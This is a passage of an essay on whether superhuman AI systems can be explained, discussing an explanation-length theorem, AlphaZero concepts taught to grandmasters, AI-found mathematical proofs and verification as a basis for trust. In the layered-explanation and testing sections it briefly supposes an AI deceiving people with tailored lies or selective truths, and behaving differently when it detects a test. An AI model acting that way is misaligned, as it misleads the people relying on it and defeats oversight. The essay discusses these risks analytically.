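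The fixed constant in the theorem can also be large. It depends on the program that interprets the explanation, and the published proof subtracts three times that program's length from the minimum. With an interpreter of 100,000 bits, the example's minimum of 400,000 bits falls to about 100,000. Human readers bring a lot of knowledge to an explanation, so an expert may need much less text than the simple calculation implies.

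Even where the theorem applies in full, partial explanations remain possible. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and want rules for AI to be based on the assumption that explanations will never be completely faithful. Those rules can still require every statement in an explanation to be true. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what people can infer from SHAP's short lists of numbers, whereas this theorem applies to every form of explanation, but only to complete ones. It doesn't establish how much of a system's behaviour a short explanation could cover, a question left for future work.

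### AlphaGo's move 37

Board games can test Yampolskiy's comparison with children, because machines already play them better than any person. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes the move as exceptionally strong and novel, and as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

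An engineer could explain a move by AlphaGo by repeating its calculations and showing that they ranked it first. That would be accurate, but a Go player would want to know what the move achieved and in which other positions a similar one would work. Players who study the game can suggest their own reasons, which may be right about Go and may help other players without describing what AlphaGo calculated.

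### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried to extract such knowledge from AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Some of what AlphaZero learned was familiar. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted the concepts that human players lacked. They searched for them in five steps:

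1. They picked positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
2. AlphaZero looks ahead through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the continuation it preferred and several worse ones.
3. They searched for a list of weights $v$, most of them zero, that gave the preferred continuation a higher total at every step, so that $v\cdot z_t^{+}>v\cdot z_t^{-}$. Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's internal activity after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse continuation. Each such list represents one concept.
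4. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted the concept. They kept only concepts that this version could learn and apply to new positions.
5. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match.

The fourth step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts, and the fifth eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would remain.

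The researchers then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept. Nobody told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

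| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

One puzzle shows how unfamiliar the ideas were. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and only then moved it to the same square. This seems to waste time, but it weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White then stands better, but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on its old square. A grandmaster who studied this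 concept called another of its moves "not natural", but improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the new puzzles were easier, or because they had learned to look for odd moves, though the researchers think players of this strength do so anyway. The weaker version of AlphaZero learned more from concept positions than from randomly chosen ones, but the researchers didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters.

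The grandmasters also learned without an explanation in words, because the method doesn't produce one. The researchers were unsure what the puzzles for a concept had in common. They described one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warned that such labels oversimplify. The players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, which some researchers count as interpretability, but neither the players nor the researchers could say how AlphaZero recognises a position that calls for the concept.

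Still, the results are evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows. They don't refute Yampolskiy, who claims only that people can't understand some of its decisions. The researchers had discarded nearly all the candidate concepts, partly because a weaker program couldn't learn them, and their students were among the best players alive. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles.

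### Proofs found by AI

A mathematical proof comes close to Yampolskiy's ideal explanation, because it contains every reason needed to establish the result. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Quanta Magazine reports. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a flat surface. Four points can form five such pairs if you join two equilateral triangles along a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than the number of points, but the model showed how to get many more pairs than that.

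Erdős's arrangements can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. These numbers form a square grid. According to OpenAI, the new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries create more pairs of points at unit distance. Number theorists knew these systems well but were surprised that they were relevant to this problem.

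The proof therefore fully explains why the conjecture is false, but not how the model found the proof, which approaches it abandoned, or what in its network led it to number theory. Human proofs usually leave this out too, and nobody thinks them less convincing for it.

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians then don't have to trust the person or AI system that produced it, but they do have to trust the checking program and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. The checker only accepts or rejects each step, so it can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone understands it.

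Human mathematicians quickly understood the proof for the Erdős problem. According to Quanta Magazine, they substantially improved the result within weeks, which would have been difficult without grasping how the proof worked. A mathematician quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* said it showed that constructions from number theory are much more relevant to such questions than experts had suspected, and expected number theorists to look at other open problems in geometry. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers said that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal.

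Other mathematicians had mixed feelings about later results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a theorem about games in which two cooperating players answer a referee's questions. If the players win a single round at most 90 per cent of the time, their chance of winning 50 separate rounds is at most about 0.5 per cent. If they receive all 50 questions at once, they might coordinate their answers, so this calculation no longer holds. A parallel repetition theorem shows that their chance still shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. The AI system proved this for players who share quantum resources.

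In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes "a complicated mix of feelings", having spent a couple of years of graduate school on parallel repetition theorems. Much of that time went into trying to understand Ran Raz's proof for non-quantum games. So proofs by human mathematicians can also be hard for specialists to follow. Whether a person or a machine wrote the proof, a specialist can keep working at it because all the reasons are on the page.

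### Explaining less, or in layers

One response to these limits is to explain only what the user needs. This suits the homeowner, and the law doesn't require the bank to provide the whole computation. Even with a hundred features, as in Yampolskiy's example, the bank can name two and state exactly what it is claiming about them.

Explanation may fail when the system itself chooses what to leave out. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced system could invent believable lies tailored to what a particular person knows and can understand. It could also mislead without lying, by giving only the true reasons that person was least likely to question. The bank therefore needs to decide in advance what an explanation must cover, such as whether the applicant's district affected the result, and have someone other than the system test the explanation.

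A longer explanation can also come in layers, as when mathematicians divide a proof into smaller results. Suppose a one-page summary refers to ten more detailed pages, each of those to ten more, and each of those to another ten. The whole explanation has 1,111 pages, but a reader who wants to check one detail needs only four. Several people could also split up the pages. Suzuki and Wang's theorem permits this because it limits only how short a complete explanation can be.

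But a reader who has checked four pages still doesn't know whether the summary is fair to the rest. If one of the 1,000 most detailed pages contains a crucial error, a random check of 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. A computer can check every page of a formal proof, but no such program exists for a claim that a business is likely to fail.

### Letting AI help people understand

Schut and colleagues suggest making their lessons interactive, so that a player could try a different move and see how AlphaZero responds. This would show players why their own ideas fail. A language model could do something similar for a proof, by working through examples or filling in a step a reader finds too brief.

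Learning from a highly capable system is safest when people can test what they have learned. In the chess study, the grandmasters taught with AlphaZero's moves had to solve new puzzles, so a persuasive but empty lesson would not have improved their scores. AlphaZero also had no incentive to mislead them. Such a test is less reassuring if the system could detect it and behave differently, or if the same system supplies the correct answers. The chess study has the second weakness, because AlphaZero's choice defined the correct move. This matters little for chess, since AlphaZero's results against other players show its strength.

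### Trust through testing and verification

People can also trust a system's results without understanding how it reaches them. In mathematics they can rely on a proof checker, and in chess they can rely on game results. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify the outputs of other systems in the same way.

Proof checking gives more assurance than testing because it covers every step of the result in question, while testing covers only a sample of past cases. If a system makes no serious mistake in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, which would mean 3,000 serious mistakes in a million decisions. This estimate also assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones, and Yampolskiy is most concerned about systems that act in new and unrestricted domains.

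Yampolskiy also fears that people will come to treat AI as an oracle. If they are used to accepting answers without explanations, they won't notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. Verification addresses this concern if someone can check each answer independently, but otherwise a system's good record may only make people less watchful. Unexplained failures are also harder to keep from happening again, because developers who don't know the cause can't tell whether they have removed it.

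### Does explanation work only where we need it least?

A pessimistic reading of these limits is that explanation works only when people don't need it. People can fully explain a tic-tac-toe program, for example, but they can also work out the best move themselves. They would most like an explanation from a system that detects what they can't, but they may be unable to follow that explanation.

The argument leaves out the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Erdős's conjecture stood for 80 years, but mathematicians improved on the proof that refuted it within weeks. The grandmasters had missed AlphaZero's moves but could learn from them once they saw the continuations. Yampolskiy also accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence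 than inventing it. Explanations are therefore most useful for answers that people couldn't have found but can still follow.

The pessimists have a stronger case when a prediction can't be checked quickly. Suppose a future model rejects the homeowner's application because it predicts, from thousands of facts about the economy, that their employer will close in eight years. The bank could still find out which changes to the application would have reversed the decision. But if its experts couldn't follow the prediction, they would have to wait eight years to learn whether it was right, and the homeowner would have gone without the loan in the meantime. The bank could decline to act on predictions its staff can't assess. It would give up some correct ones, the loss Yampolskiy warns about, but for a home loan that seems better than a refusal nobody at the bank can defend.
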